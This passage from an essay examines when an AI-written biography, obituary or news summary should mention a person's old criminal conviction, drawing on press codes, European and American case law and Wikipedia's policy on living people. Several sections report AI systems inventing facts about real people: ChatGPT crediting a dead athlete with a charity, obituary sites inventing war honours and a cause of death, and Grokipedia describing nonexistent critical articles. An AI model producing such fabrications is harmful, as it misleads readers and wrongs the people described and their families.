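The same philosophers disagree about unflattering truths. If the dead person's own wishes are what matters, there is a reason to stay silent about the teacher and possibly about Richard. Kant would accuse Richard, but Kant's principles don't settle the teacher's case. If only the living matter, the answer depends on who is grieving and who needs to know, and it can change over time. R.'s burglary falls between the two cases. He wronged someone else, but he was young and never held power, and his children are still mourning.

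## When a past conviction belongs in an account

R. did commit the burglary, and it came out in open court, so the law will rarely stop anyone from mentioning it. Whether to mention it is a matter of judgement. Journalists have more practice at making that judgement than most people, because anyone they name in a story may have a court record.

### Press codes

The best-known American code of journalism ethics is the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics*, which the society cannot enforce. The 2014 version holds that legal access to information does not by itself justify publishing it, and that private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than people who seek power or attention. Under the code, journalists should also avoid lurid curiosity and consider how long a story will remain available.

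These principles count against printing R.'s burglary without a reason, but none is specific to old convictions. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026), a member of the committee revising the code pointed out that only one passage directly addressed police, crime and court reporting; that passage is about suspects.

Members of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) approved a revision of its Code of Ethics in October 2026, with 93% in favour. SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists machine-generated content and fairness in reporting allegations among the subjects of the changes. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), the August draft made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they used. By that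 principle, a newspaper that prints an AI-written profile is responsible for any unfair sentence in it.

Most large British newspapers follow the Editors' Code, and the regulator IPSO rules on complaints under it. Under Clause 9 (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026), newspapers should not generally identify the relatives or friends of people convicted or accused of crime without their consent, unless they are "genuinely relevant to the story". Press Gazette's *Mail Online breached code by revealing crimes of man's family* reports that IPSO upheld a man's complaint after Mail Online included two of his relatives' convictions in a story about his supposed romance with an heiress. By the same reasoning, an article about R.'s daughter opening a bakery should not mention her father's burglary. Clause 9 has no rule on the offender's own old convictions, but relevance to the story is a sensible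 test for those too.

Germany's press code, Deutscher Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), allows the press to identify an offender only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs the offender's interest in protection. Exceptionally serious crimes usually meet that condition, as do offences that conflict with the person's office or role in society. When a newspaper returns to an old case, it should normally leave out the offender's name and photograph so as not to hinder their return to ordinary life. This reason grows stronger as more time passes after the conviction. The code also makes publishers responsible for artificially generated content.

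A German newspaper can therefore still write about a 1987 burglary without naming the burglar, but a chatbot asked about R. by name must either mention the burglary or leave it out.

### Newsrooms reconsider old stories

Codes of this kind were little help to people whose names were already in a newspaper's online archive, where any employer could find them.

Cleveland.com, a news site in Ohio, began accepting requests in 2018 to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. A committee from the newsroom considers each request. It generally refuses requests about violence, sex crimes or corruption by public officials. The site also cut back on naming people accused of minor crimes in new stories and on publishing their police photographs.

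The Boston Globe started a similar programme, Fresh Start, in January 2021. People apply online, and a group of journalists decides whether to add the outcome of a case, remove a name or keep the story out of search results. Public figures and people who committed serious crimes have to make a much stronger case. Brian McGrory, then the Globe's editor, said the paper had never meant a short and fairly inconsequential story to affect an ordinary person's future.

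In June 2021 the Associated Press (AP), whose stories appear in newspapers around the world, stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes when it was unlikely to cover the case after the arrest. It also stopped running stories whose main attraction was an embarrassing police photograph. It still names suspects in significant cases, such as violent crimes and abuses of public trust, or when a suspect is on the run.

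The AP stopped naming suspects in minor crime stories partly because it seldom learned how the cases ended. If a prosecutor dropped the charge, the story would stay online unchanged. IPSO's *Guidance on court reporting* says that, as good practice, a newspaper that reports the start of a trial should also report its conclusion. A news agency cannot do that for every shoplifting arrest, so leaving out the name is more realistic.

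Removal schemes help only people who know about them and are willing to describe a painful episode of their lives to a committee of strangers. The AP's policy protects even suspects who have never heard of the AP. An AI system is closer to the AP's position because it decides what to include each time it writes, and most of the people it describes will never know it wrote about them.

### British and European law on old convictions

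The UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 created the category of spent convictions. Once a conviction is spent, the law treats the person "for all purposes in law" as if it had not happened, according to the High Court's *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), an official summary of two linked cases. The time before a conviction becomes spent has changed several times, but under the original rules a prison sentence of up to two and a half years became spent within ten years if the person did not reoffend. R.'s burglary conviction was almost certainly spent by 1997.

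Under the Act, a person with a spent conviction can win a defamation claim over an accurate report of it only by proving malice. Malice here means an irrelevant, spiteful or improper motive, which differs from actual malice in American law. A neighbour who posted R.'s conviction online to punish him for a quarrel over parking might have been liable, while a reporter who honestly thought readers should know about it would not have been. The rule is hard to apply to a chatbot because it has no spite, though the person using it may be acting out of spite.

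Data protection law gives people with old convictions another way to make them harder to find. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can sometimes require a search engine to stop showing a link when somebody searches for their name. Two businessmen, identified only as NT1 and NT2, each asked Google to do this for reports of their spent convictions. Mr Justice Warby refused NT1's request and granted NT2's.

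NT1 had received four years in prison for conspiracy to account falsely, after denying the charge at trial. He was still in business, had never accepted his guilt, and had misled the public and the court. Warby concluded that the reports still helped protect people who might deal with him.

NT2 had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to carry out surveillance and received a six-month sentence. He showed genuine remorse and now worked in a different field, and Warby saw no sign that he would reoffend. Warby also found that a national newspaper article had misled readers about the extent of NT2's crime and falsely suggested that he had profited from it. He ordered Google to delist the links but awarded no damages, because Google had taken reasonable care.

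The judge watched both men give evidence and formed a view of their honesty, which a language model cannot do from a handful of news articles. But the written record would have been enough to see that NT1's conviction was more relevant than NT2's. NT1's crime was dishonesty in business and he was still in business, while NT2's crime had almost nothing to do with his current work.

Warby also thought that "right to be forgotten" was a misleading name. Delisting leaves the article online and removes it only from the results of searches for the person's name, so Google can still show it to somebody who searches for the crime or the court. Asking a chatbot to describe a named person is much more like searching for that name than like visiting an archive.

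The European Court of Human Rights has accepted a more intrusive remedy, the removal of a name from a newspaper's online archive. In July 2023 it upheld, by 12 votes to 5, an order by Belgian courts that the publisher of Le Soir remove the name of a driver from a 1994 article. The article was about a road accident that killed two people and injured three (Tomlinson, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*, 2023). The driver was later convicted, served his sentence and gained formal rehabilitation, but years later the article was still easy to find by searching for his name (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Belgium*, 2023).

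In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the majority of the European Court of Human Rights recognised that press archives should remain intact, but found that the Belgian courts had properly considered how serious the events were, that the article had no topical, historical or scientific interest, and that the driver was not well known. The dissenters have a good case, since delisting would have hidden the article from most people who searched for the driver and left the archive as Le Soir published it. A fair biography does not require altering an archive, so a developer can accept the majority's factors without endorsing the change to Le Soir's archive.

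### Public records in the United States

American courts were at first somewhat sympathetic to people who had left their past behind. In *Melvin v. Reid* (1931), a woman who had been acquitted of murder, and had since married and made a new life, sued the makers of a film that told her story under her maiden name. A California court let her sue, though it accepted that the facts in the trial record were open to anyone. In *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.*, the California Supreme Court identified this as the state's first case to recognise invasion of privacy as a ground for suing. The same court went further in *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest* (1971), finding a strong public interest in protecting the identities of rehabilitated offenders.

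The US Supreme Court then moved the law the other way. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a reporter learned the name of a rape and murder victim from an indictment a court clerk showed him. He broadcast the name, although a Georgia law forbade it, and the victim's father sued. History News Network's *Steven Gates' Case Could Affect Work Of Historians* explains that the justices refused to hold the media liable for truthfully publishing information from public judicial records.

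In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the California Supreme Court overruled *Briscoe* and ended the protection it had offered. The claimant had served a prison term for a felony and afterwards lived what the court called "an obscure, lawful life". In 2001 a television documentary told the story of his crime. The court held that he could not sue over facts taken from public court records. Prison Legal News' *Rehabilitated California Ex-Cons Have No Privacy Protection from Media Productions* notes that the ruling does not cover sealed records or untruthful reports.

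An American developer can therefore usually let its model accurately repeat a conviction from an open court record, however old. That is a reason not to leave the decision to lawyers alone. Nobody in *Gates* had to decide whether the documentary needed to use Gates's name, and SPJ's distinction between legal access to information and a good reason to publish it is most useful where the law permits nearly everything.

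### The dead priest's convictions

*M.L. v. Slovakia*, a 2021 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerns a Catholic parish priest who was convicted in 1999 of sexually abusing a boy and in 2002 of disorderly conduct, for a consensual act with a man in a public place. He complied with the terms of his conditional sentence, and both convictions became spent, the second in 2003. He died in 2006.

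Between March and May 2008, three tabloids ran front-page stories about him. They gave his full name and intimate details of his life, and one printed photographs. They reported that he had confessed before killing himself and that the Church had kept him out of prison by guaranteeing his good behaviour. His mother sued the three publishers. She denied that he had killed himself and objected that both convictions were spent.

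Several of the journalists could not remember their sources for the stories. A mayor quoted in one article said he had not spoken to any newspaper, and the bishop's office said no journalist had contacted it. One publisher produced part of a statement supposedly made by the priest, but it matched nothing in the criminal files.

In 2012 a district court ordered the publishers to apologise for the false claims, but not to pay damages. An appeal court sent the case back, and in 2014 the district court ruled against the mother. It now held that a priest had to tolerate more criticism than an ordinary person, and that the journalists' other sources were credible in light of his conviction. Two higher courts left that ruling in place.

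The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Slovakia had failed to protect the mother's private life, and awarded her the €5,000 she had claimed. It held that a conviction does not remove a person's right to be forgotten, especially once the conviction is spent. The Slovak courts had not separated facts from opinions, had accepted unverified claims, and had never properly weighed the family's interests against the newspapers'.

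The ruling still allowed newspapers to mention the 1999 conviction. The judges accepted that sexual abuse by clergy, and the Church's response to it, were matters of public interest, and that a newspaper may use one man's case to illustrate a wider problem. But the tabloids could have done this with the facts in the publicly available criminal files, and readers did not need the photograph or the details of his intimate life.

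*The alarming human rights ruling on freedom of speech* criticises the decision for giving publishers a new reason to worry about what they write about the dead. 5RB's *ECtHR upholds Article 8 breach in relation to reputation*, a note from a London group of media barristers, also describes the decision as a challenge to the rule against suing over defamation of the dead. The worry is reasonable, because the judges considered the articles' sensational tone as well as their errors, and courts and editors will often disagree about tone. But a newspaper that had reported the conviction soberly and checked the rest would have had a much stronger defence.

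The judges' treatment of time is less convincing. They explained that people with old convictions have an interest in rejoining society, and then treated the age of the priest's convictions as a point against the newspapers, even though he was dead and could not rejoin it. Slovakia's government had argued, with some support from earlier cases, that the public interest in open discussion of a dead person grows with time. The passing years usually strengthen the case for silence about a living person, but they weaken it after death, as relatives' grief fades and the subject becomes history.

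Once the Slovak courts knew of one real conviction, they found it easy to believe other, unverified claims. A model could make the same mistake if its text about someone is mostly about a crime, so it needs a source for each further accusation, just as it would if the person had no conviction.

### When the subject has been killed

People who die violently often have their records searched within hours. The German code is based on the view that readers seldom need to know who a victim was to understand a crime. It normally requires newspapers to get consent from the victim, relatives or another authorised person before printing the name, unless the victim was a public figure.

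In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old, and protests followed across the United States. On the day of Brown's funeral, the New York Times printed a profile that called him "no angel" and mentioned drinking, drugs, rap lyrics and a scuffle. Brown had no adult criminal record, so the article is an example of a wider habit of examining a dead person's character.

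Many readers thought the article implied that Brown had partly deserved to die. The paper's national editor at first defended the article as a balanced portrait and explained that the phrase referred to an opening scene in which Brown believed he had seen an angel. The reporter later said he wished he had changed the phrase. Margaret Sullivan, the public editor, who independently assessed such complaints, called the wording a mistake. She also criticised the profile's timing and the decision to pair it with one of the officer.

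The profile also described a shop theft that the police said Brown had committed shortly before the shooting. The theft plausibly belonged in the story because, unlike his taste in lyrics, it might help to explain his encounter with the officer.

Experiments suggest that such details affect whom readers blame. Kristin Dukes and Sarah Gaither (2017) gave participants an account of a fatal shooting and varied the victim's race and the description of him. Some participants read negative details that matched stereotypes of Black men, and others read favourable details that contradicted them. Those who read the negative details blamed the victim more for his own death and were more lenient towards the shooter, whether the victim was Black or White. Each description combined several details, so the result does not show how much a single old conviction would matter. Some of the difference may also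 have arisen because the favourable details made readers more sympathetic than a plain account would.

In 1985 Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks isolated the effect of a defendant's criminal record, rather than a victim's, by giving mock jurors summaries of criminal trials. Jurors who learned of an earlier conviction were more likely to find the defendant guilty, particularly if it was for the same type of crime. The judge's instructions allowed them to use the record only to decide whether the defendant was a credible witness, but the record made no clear difference to how credible they found him. Telling readers to give a fact its proper weight may therefore do little good once they have read it.

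A victim's criminal record is occasionally relevant. If the killer claims self-defence, an earlier conviction for violence may bear on who started the fight, and it matters more if the killer knew about it. The record is also relevant if the killing was revenge for the victim's crime. But if a stranger had killed R. in the street in 2026, R.'s burglary in 1987 would explain nothing about the attack, and mentioning it in a news summary would invite readers to look for a connection.

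### A relevance test

The codes and the court cases rely on many of the same considerations, which can be combined into a test for generated accounts.

| Consideration | Favours mentioning the conviction | Favours leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | It bears on the person's public role or on the event described | Nothing else in the account depends on it |
| Seriousness | Grave harm or a betrayal of trust | A minor offence |
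| Time passed | Recent | Long ago, or spent |
| Later conduct | Similar offences since, or continued deception | A long period without offending |
| Finality | A conviction that still stands | A charge with no known outcome, an acquittal or a conviction that a court has overturned |
| Purpose of the request | The user needs it for a legitimate decision or is asking about the case | A general question about the person |

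An AI system should first check whether the case has been decided, because an unresolved charge is not a conviction. An account of a government minister may still have to mention that she is awaiting trial, but it should make clear that she has only been charged. If the system cannot find the outcome of an old charge against a private individual, it should nearly always leave the charge out.

After that, the conviction's connection to the subject of the account should count most. The retired nurse's shoplifting conviction from her student days has no bearing on her career, so a short account should omit it. If she had stolen morphine from her patients, the account should include the conviction even after thirty years, because it concerns the work that the account is about.

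If a conviction has no connection to the subject of the account, only its seriousness can justify mentioning it. A murder is normally serious enough, because almost any account of a murderer's life would be badly incomplete without it, but most thefts are not. Many cases in between depend on how long ago the conviction was and how the person has behaved since. After the person's death, however, the passage of time should not count automatically in favour of leaving the conviction out, for the reason shown by the Slovak case.

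None of the sources ranks the considerations this way. The German code leaves editors to weigh them case by case, which suits an editor who has time to think. A model that answers millions of questions needs a more definite order, though this one will sometimes give the wrong result.

A conviction that passes the test should still be kept in proportion to the rest of the person's life. The account should state the offence, date and outcome once, in neutral words, and give the person's age if they were very young. The conviction belongs in the first sentence only if the person is known mainly for the crime. If mentioning a minor conviction would take up a third of a three-sentence answer, that is a reason to write a longer answer or leave the conviction out.

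### The four requests about R.

The user who wants a short biography hasn't said what it is for, so the test depends on R. himself. He was a private individual who committed one burglary at 19. The burglary had nothing to do with driving buses, and he lived another thirty-nine years without a further conviction. The biography should leave the burglary out.

If R. had told a local newspaper that he founded the boxing club because of his own time in trouble, the burglary would be part of the reason the club existed. A biography could then mention it in the way he did. His work with teenagers is a weaker reason to mention it, because a burglary from before the club opened is weak evidence of whether they were safe with him.

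The system should write the obituary from what the family supplies and not search for a court record to add. R.'s daughter may not know about the burglary, and she should not learn of it from a draft of her father's obituary. If the family want to mention it, perhaps because he was proud of how he had changed, the system should help them. It should not volunteer a claim that he was never in trouble with the police.

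Whether the summary of the news report should mention the burglary depends on the report. If the burglary takes up one line near the end of a long article, a three-sentence summary can omit it along with most of the other details. If the article is about how a former burglar came to run a boxing club, a summary that omits the burglary would misrepresent the article. If the article does not mention the conviction, the system should not add it from elsewhere.

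An old conviction is most likely to be relevant in a background check, but here the first problem is whether the record belongs to the applicant. R. is dead and his namesake is in prison, so neither can be the applicant. The system should say that a name alone does not show whose criminal record it is, and suggest an official check in which the applicant takes part.

Suppose instead that the applicant did commit a burglary in 1987. For most jobs in England the conviction would be spent, and an AI system that supplied it would undo the protection the official check provides. A recent, unspent conviction for fraud would be different if the job involved handling other people's money. The employer has a legitimate purpose in both cases, but only the fraud is relevant to the decision.

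### Objections

Readers know that any short biography leaves out nearly everything, so omitting a true conviction deceives them only if it makes the rest of the account misleading on a point that matters. For example, it would be deceptive to describe NT1 as an experienced businessman without mentioning his false accounting. Describing R. as a bus driver who ran a boxing club doesn't mislead readers in this way.

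The decision is harder when a user asks directly whether R. ever had a conviction. The system must not answer "no". It could decline to discuss the records of private individuals, but it would have to do the same for people with no record, or its refusal would reveal the conviction. When the user has a good reason to know and the source clearly concerns the right man, a plain answer is better.

A more serious objection is that silence protects people who go on to harm others. Most people may see an old conviction for assaulting a partner as a single lapse, but the next partner may not. The test allows for this, since repeated offences count as later conduct and a violent record is connected to whether somebody is safe to live with. In England and Wales, people can also ask the police about a partner's history of abuse under Clare's Law. But official schemes can be slow, many people have never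 heard of them, and a frightened user may not explain why she is asking. A cautious system will sometimes withhold a fact she needed. That harm is a reason to give violent and sexual offences much more weight than burglary or theft, even when they are old.

A rule that hid old crimes from researchers would also harm historians' work. Lawyers for news organisations made a similar argument in the *Gates* case, saying that *Briscoe* discouraged documentary makers. Considering the purpose of a request helps to avoid this harm. Somebody studying burglary trials in R.'s town in the 1980s should get an answer that includes R.'s trial, though the study may not need his name. The court file and the newspaper archive also remain unchanged. But if people rely on chatbots instead of archives, a fact that every short account omits may become almost as hard to find as a deleted one.

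## Conventions of biography, obituary and fiction

R.'s burglary might deserve a paragraph in a history of crime in his town, a line in a newspaper obituary and no mention in a death notice his children pay for. All three could be fair, because readers expect different things from each. A chatbot can write any of them, and a user can easily copy the text into a setting it was not written for.

### Wikipedia's rules for living people

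In May 2005 somebody created a hoax Wikipedia article about the American journalist John Seigenthaler that called him a suspect in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert Kennedy. It stayed online for about four months. Wikipedia's volunteers have since developed some of the most detailed public rules for short accounts of living people.

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons (May 2024 version) says that editors must cite a reliable published source for any statement that somebody is likely to challenge. If a contentious statement has no good source, editors should delete it immediately and without discussion, even if it is flattering. Anyone who wants to restore it must supply the evidence. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, argued in 2006 that editors should not even leave a possible libel in place with a "citation needed" tag.

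Wikipedia editors may not use court records to support a claim about a living person. They also may not rely on tabloids alone, or on blogs and social media posts by anyone but the subject. A conviction that appears only in a court file therefore stays out of the article until a reliable publication discusses it. American law is much more permissive, but Wikipedia's rule is useful because a reporter or historian who wrote about the case has probably checked that the file concerns the right person.

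Editors writing about someone who is not well known should include only what is relevant to the reason that person has an article. They should leave out addresses and phone numbers, and often the names of relatives. Someone known for a single event usually gets no article unless the event was significant and the person's part in it was large and well documented. John Hinckley Jr., who shot President Reagan, meets these conditions.

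A well-documented allegation against a public figure belongs in the article even if the subject hates it, but the article must present it as an allegation and include any denial. If the subject is not a public figure, editors must "seriously consider" leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them.

Editors must also use neutral section headings and give each matter due weight, so a minor dispute should not fill half an article. The policy requires biographies to be fair at all times, whereas Wikipedians tolerate lopsided articles on most other subjects because somebody will improve them later. The case for constant fairness is even stronger for a generated account, since nobody will improve an answer after the user has read it.

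The policy normally stops applying once a reliable source confirms a death. Editors can extend it for six months, a year or "two years at the outside", mainly for contentious material that affects living relatives and friends, such as a possible suicide. Without such confirmation, the policy covers anyone born within the past 115 years. This precaution is useful now that AI-generated obituaries of living celebrities circulate online. *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity death hoaxes* (Smith, 2025) identifies Jackie Chan as one target.

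According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, the policy's drafters considered "do no harm" as a rule of thumb. Under the 2024 version, editors need only consider the possibility of harm. This is more sensible, because an accurate article about a corrupt minister harms him but should still be available to readers.

### One conviction, three placements

Suppose a local history site has a short entry on R. The entry could begin, "R. was a convicted burglar and bus driver." It could describe his job and the boxing club, then add that a court convicted him of burglary in 1987, when he was 19. Or it could leave the conviction out.

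The first version presents the burglary as part of who he was, and readers will have it in mind when they reach his work with teenagers. The second says when the burglary happened and how old he was, so readers can see how much of his life came afterwards. Under the relevance test for old convictions, a few sentences about R. should leave the burglary out, but a full-length biography would need the second version.

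Wikipedia's style guide requires the opening paragraph of a biography to explain why the person is notable and to reflect the balance of reliable sources. Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Biographies* records a formal debate on whether that paragraph should include "convicted felon" or "convicted sex offender" when the subject is notable for something else. The debate came after editors had repeatedly reversed one another's changes to the first sentences of the articles on Jeffrey Epstein and Harvey Weinstein. Weinstein was a famous film producer long before his conviction, but so much of the later coverage concerns his crimes that an opening paragraph without them would not reflect the sources.

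On 30 May 2024 a New York jury found Donald Trump guilty of falsifying business records. The foreperson began reading the 34 verdicts at about 5 p.m. *National cable networks get in on the action* (Bri, JPxG and Smallbones, 2024) reports that by 5:07, with the jury still in the box, an editor had added "convicted felon" to the first sentence of his Wikipedia article. *Should Donald Trump's biography lead with "convicted felon"?*, by the public relations firm Beutler Ink, notes that other editors soon removed it. The article needed to mention the verdict, but that does not mean the verdict belonged in the first sentence within minutes.

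The choice of noun matters too. The Associated Press's stylebook tells journalists not to use "felon", "convict" or "ex-con" as nouns, according to The Marshall Project (2024), a criminal justice news organisation that advised on the relevant chapter. Marquette University Law School describes an experiment in which half the respondents rated the risk posed by "convicted criminals" and the other half rated the risk posed by "people convicted of crime". The wording made no apparent difference for property and drug offences, but for violent offences, respondents thought the "criminals" significantly more likely to reoffend. They were judging groups in the abstract, so the effect in a biography could be larger or smaller.

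A model can treat the same conviction differently from one answer to the next. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tested whether models respond differently to users of different backgrounds. It includes several one-line descriptions of a former US congressman written by Gemma 3, a small open model. The man had gone to prison over campaign funds and had been free for years. One answer stated that he was still serving his sentence, another that he faced "ongoing legal challenges", and a third mentioned only his famous father and his years in Congress. These answers are too few to show that the user's background caused the differences. His offence concerned his public office, so even one line about him should probably mention it, and should make clear that his sentence is over.

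### Who commissions the account

Readers judge what a text leaves out partly by who asked for it.

| Kind of text | Who commissions it | What readers expect | An omission that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death notice | The family, who often pay for it | Dates, relatives, funeral details, affection | A surviving child or partner |
| Eulogy | Family or friends | Gratitude and a few honest stories | Serious harm to people in the room, if the speaker calls the dead person blameless |
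| Newspaper obituary | An editor | Why the life mattered, failures included | The scandal that ended a career |
| National biographical dictionary | Its editors, who choose a specialist | Checked facts and a brief judgement | Misconduct that later research has established |
| Critical biography | A publisher, or the author alone | Full evidence and an argument | Evidence against the author's own view |

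Readers know that families write death notices, so a notice that omits a father's conviction doesn't deceive them. A newspaper obituary that omits a banker's fraud misleads them, because they assume a reporter looked into his life. In a eulogy, a man who boxed at R.'s club might mention that R. used to talk about the burglary he had committed, and most of the mourners would take it as praise.

A national dictionary has more distance. The *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* includes only the dead and lists the sources for each entry. A critical biographer has the most space and the most freedom to interpret. A biographer who has the family's cooperation may see private letters but feel obliged to be kind, while one who doesn't can write more freely but may miss what the letters would have shown. Readers need to know whether the family cooperated.

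When a user asks a chatbot who R. was, the answer does not belong to any of these kinds. Nobody close to him commissioned it, and no reporter looked into his life. But it will probably read like a reference entry, and the user is likely to trust it like one. It therefore needs to have a reference entry's neutral tone and to protect his privacy as Wikipedia does for people who are not well known.

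The user's purpose can also be unclear. A request for an obituary may come from a grieving daughter or a local editor. If the editor prints a text written like a death notice under a reporter's name, readers will assume that the reporter looked into whatever it leaves out and found nothing.

### Machine-written obituaries

Brandon Hunter, who had played basketball for the Boston Celtics and the Orlando Magic, died in September 2023. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried an obituary headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". It said he had "handed away" and had "performed in 67 video games".

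The obituary came from a publisher named Race Track, whose only byline was "Editor". Tangermann compared it with a TMZ Sports story and found the same structure with many of the words changed (*Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player "Useless"*). In 2020, Microsoft had dismissed the journalists who vetted MSN's content. It removed the obituary after the complaints but kept carrying new Race Track articles for a time, including one that put a Formula 1 driver in the "Purple Bull" team (Tangermann, *MSN Deletes Plagiarized, Incoherent AI Articles, Then Continues Cranking Out More*).

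Many readers blamed AI for an obituary that said "useless" instead of "dead". In *Don't Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, the journalism professor Charles Seife argues that the cause was probably an "article spinner", an older kind of program that disguises copied text by swapping in synonyms. This is the better explanation, because a language model is unlikely to make that substitution in an obituary.

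Seife then asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter. The result was clean and polite, and it credited him with founding a charity for underprivileged young people. Seife found no such charity in official listings, though another garbled obituary online also mentioned one. Readers noticed "useless" at once, but few would think to check the charity. Obituaries of athletes often mention charitable work, so a model may include some even when it has no facts about it, much as it supplies a date when asked for an unknown birthday.

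Flattering errors can hurt families too. Fast Company Middle East reports on four siblings who wrote a short notice about their father. Less than two days later, they found longer versions on the website BNN, one of which said he had received honours for his service during the Korean War, though he had never seen combat. Anyone who knew him might have thought his children had made it up. In CNET's *Digital Grave-Robbing*, a writer describes finding an AI-generated obituary of his sister within hours of her death. She had died of lymphoma, but the obituary gave the cause as autism and described a funeral that had not yet happened. The AI Incident Database lists several websites that published such obituaries without the families' knowledge.

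Other families choose to use AI. Passare, which makes software for funeral homes, says its tool has written tens of thousands of obituaries, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026) features a woman who asked ChatGPT to draft her own obituary after she turned 80. Hare, who writes obituaries for the Tampa Bay Times, thinks such tools might spare grieving relatives a chore, but would not use one for the reported obituaries that journalists write. That division is reasonable, since a family can check a notice against what it already knows.

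### Grokipedia's biographies

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, in October 2025. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's original articles with Wikipedia's. More than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Among the rest, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's blacklist is not a neutral measure, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company, but separate ratings of websites' reliability also favoured Wikipedia.

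A later study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), classified by source type nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles from the two encyclopedias, collected in September 2026. Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications by campaign groups and think tanks. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's most-cited sources, but they counted websites rather than individual works, and they studied the launch version. Both studies cover all subjects. For biographies, the main worry is the user-generated material, because Wikipedia bars most of it as a source on living people.

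An article can also be slanted even when every fact in it is true. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia begins its sentence about it with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates which side a sentence's author supports. By this measure, Grokipedia's article in February 2026 was more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats.

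They then compared the articles of 1,022 politicians with their voting records in Congress. More conservative politicians had articles with a more conservative apparent slant, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's articles were further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative. Articles on candidates backed by Musk's political committee showed no extra shift. One possible explanation is that the model describes each politician as their supporters would. But the program that measures slant cannot fully distinguish taking a side from describing one, so part of the effect may come from longer accounts of what politicians believe.

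*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) asked language models to rate how favourably each encyclopedia portrayed politicians, and found that Grokipedia portrayed those on the right significantly more favourably than Wikipedia did. Politicians' ideology explained about 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. The ratings varied noticeably between models, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

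Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, described his Grokipedia entry in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026). The basic facts were right and more detailed than Wikipedia's. But under "Controversies and Criticism", the entry described newspaper articles that did not exist. In one passage, a National Review writer accused him of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. In fact, Savage had criticised that writer, who admitted the main error. Savage thinks Grok was trying hard to produce conservative criticism. The heading may also have contributed, because a model that has to fill a section on controversies with too little material is likely to invent some.

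The inventions were hard to remove. Savage recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (2026) that Grok rejected a first request partly because it relied on his own blog, although no independent source reports that an imaginary article was never published. Grok accepted the correction about the plea agreement only after being given a press release showing that the agreement came after the article that supposedly misquoted it. On Wikipedia, anyone who wanted to keep the accusation would have had to find a source for it.

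Even that route has since closed. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that Grokipedia had made no decisions on suggested edits after late April and had 13,002 waiting. They also cite an analysis that counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, so an error in one of its biographies can reach people who have never visited the site.

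### Satire, novels and invented quotations

A satirist or novelist may invent things about a real person that would be indefensible in a biography. In 1983 the magazine *Hustler* printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a grotesque sexual encounter. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not recover damages for the distress it caused, because nobody could reasonably have taken the parody as fact. The page carried a small disclaimer at the foot, but the absurdity of the text already made clear that it was not serious.

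Historical fiction is meant to be believable, so it needs a different safeguard. Marguerite Yourcenar wrote *Memoirs of Hadrian* (1951) in the Roman emperor's voice and added a note on her sources and where she had departed from them, so readers could enjoy the voice and still learn what the evidence supported. The *Mephisto* litigation shows how much harder this is when the person a character is based on has recently died and readers recognise him.

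Readers of nonfiction take quotation marks to mean that somebody used those words, so quotation marks make a stronger claim than most fictional devices. The Greek historian Thucydides admitted composing speeches to suit the occasion while keeping to the general sense of what people said, which a modern biographer could not do. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that even a deliberate change to a quotation is not knowing falsity unless it materially changes the meaning. The ethical standard should be higher for a model, which can easily paraphrase instead. A model should not put invented words in quotation marks in any text that readers will take as factual, even if the words are a kind sentence attributed to R. in his obituary.

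In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised a first interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has stayed out of public view since a skiing accident in 2013. An AI system had produced his answers. The cover encouraged people to believe that he had spoken, hinting otherwise only by saying that the interview sounded deceptively real, and the article explained the use of AI only at the end. The publisher apologised and dismissed the editor, and Schumacher's family later received compensation.

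### Speaking as the dead

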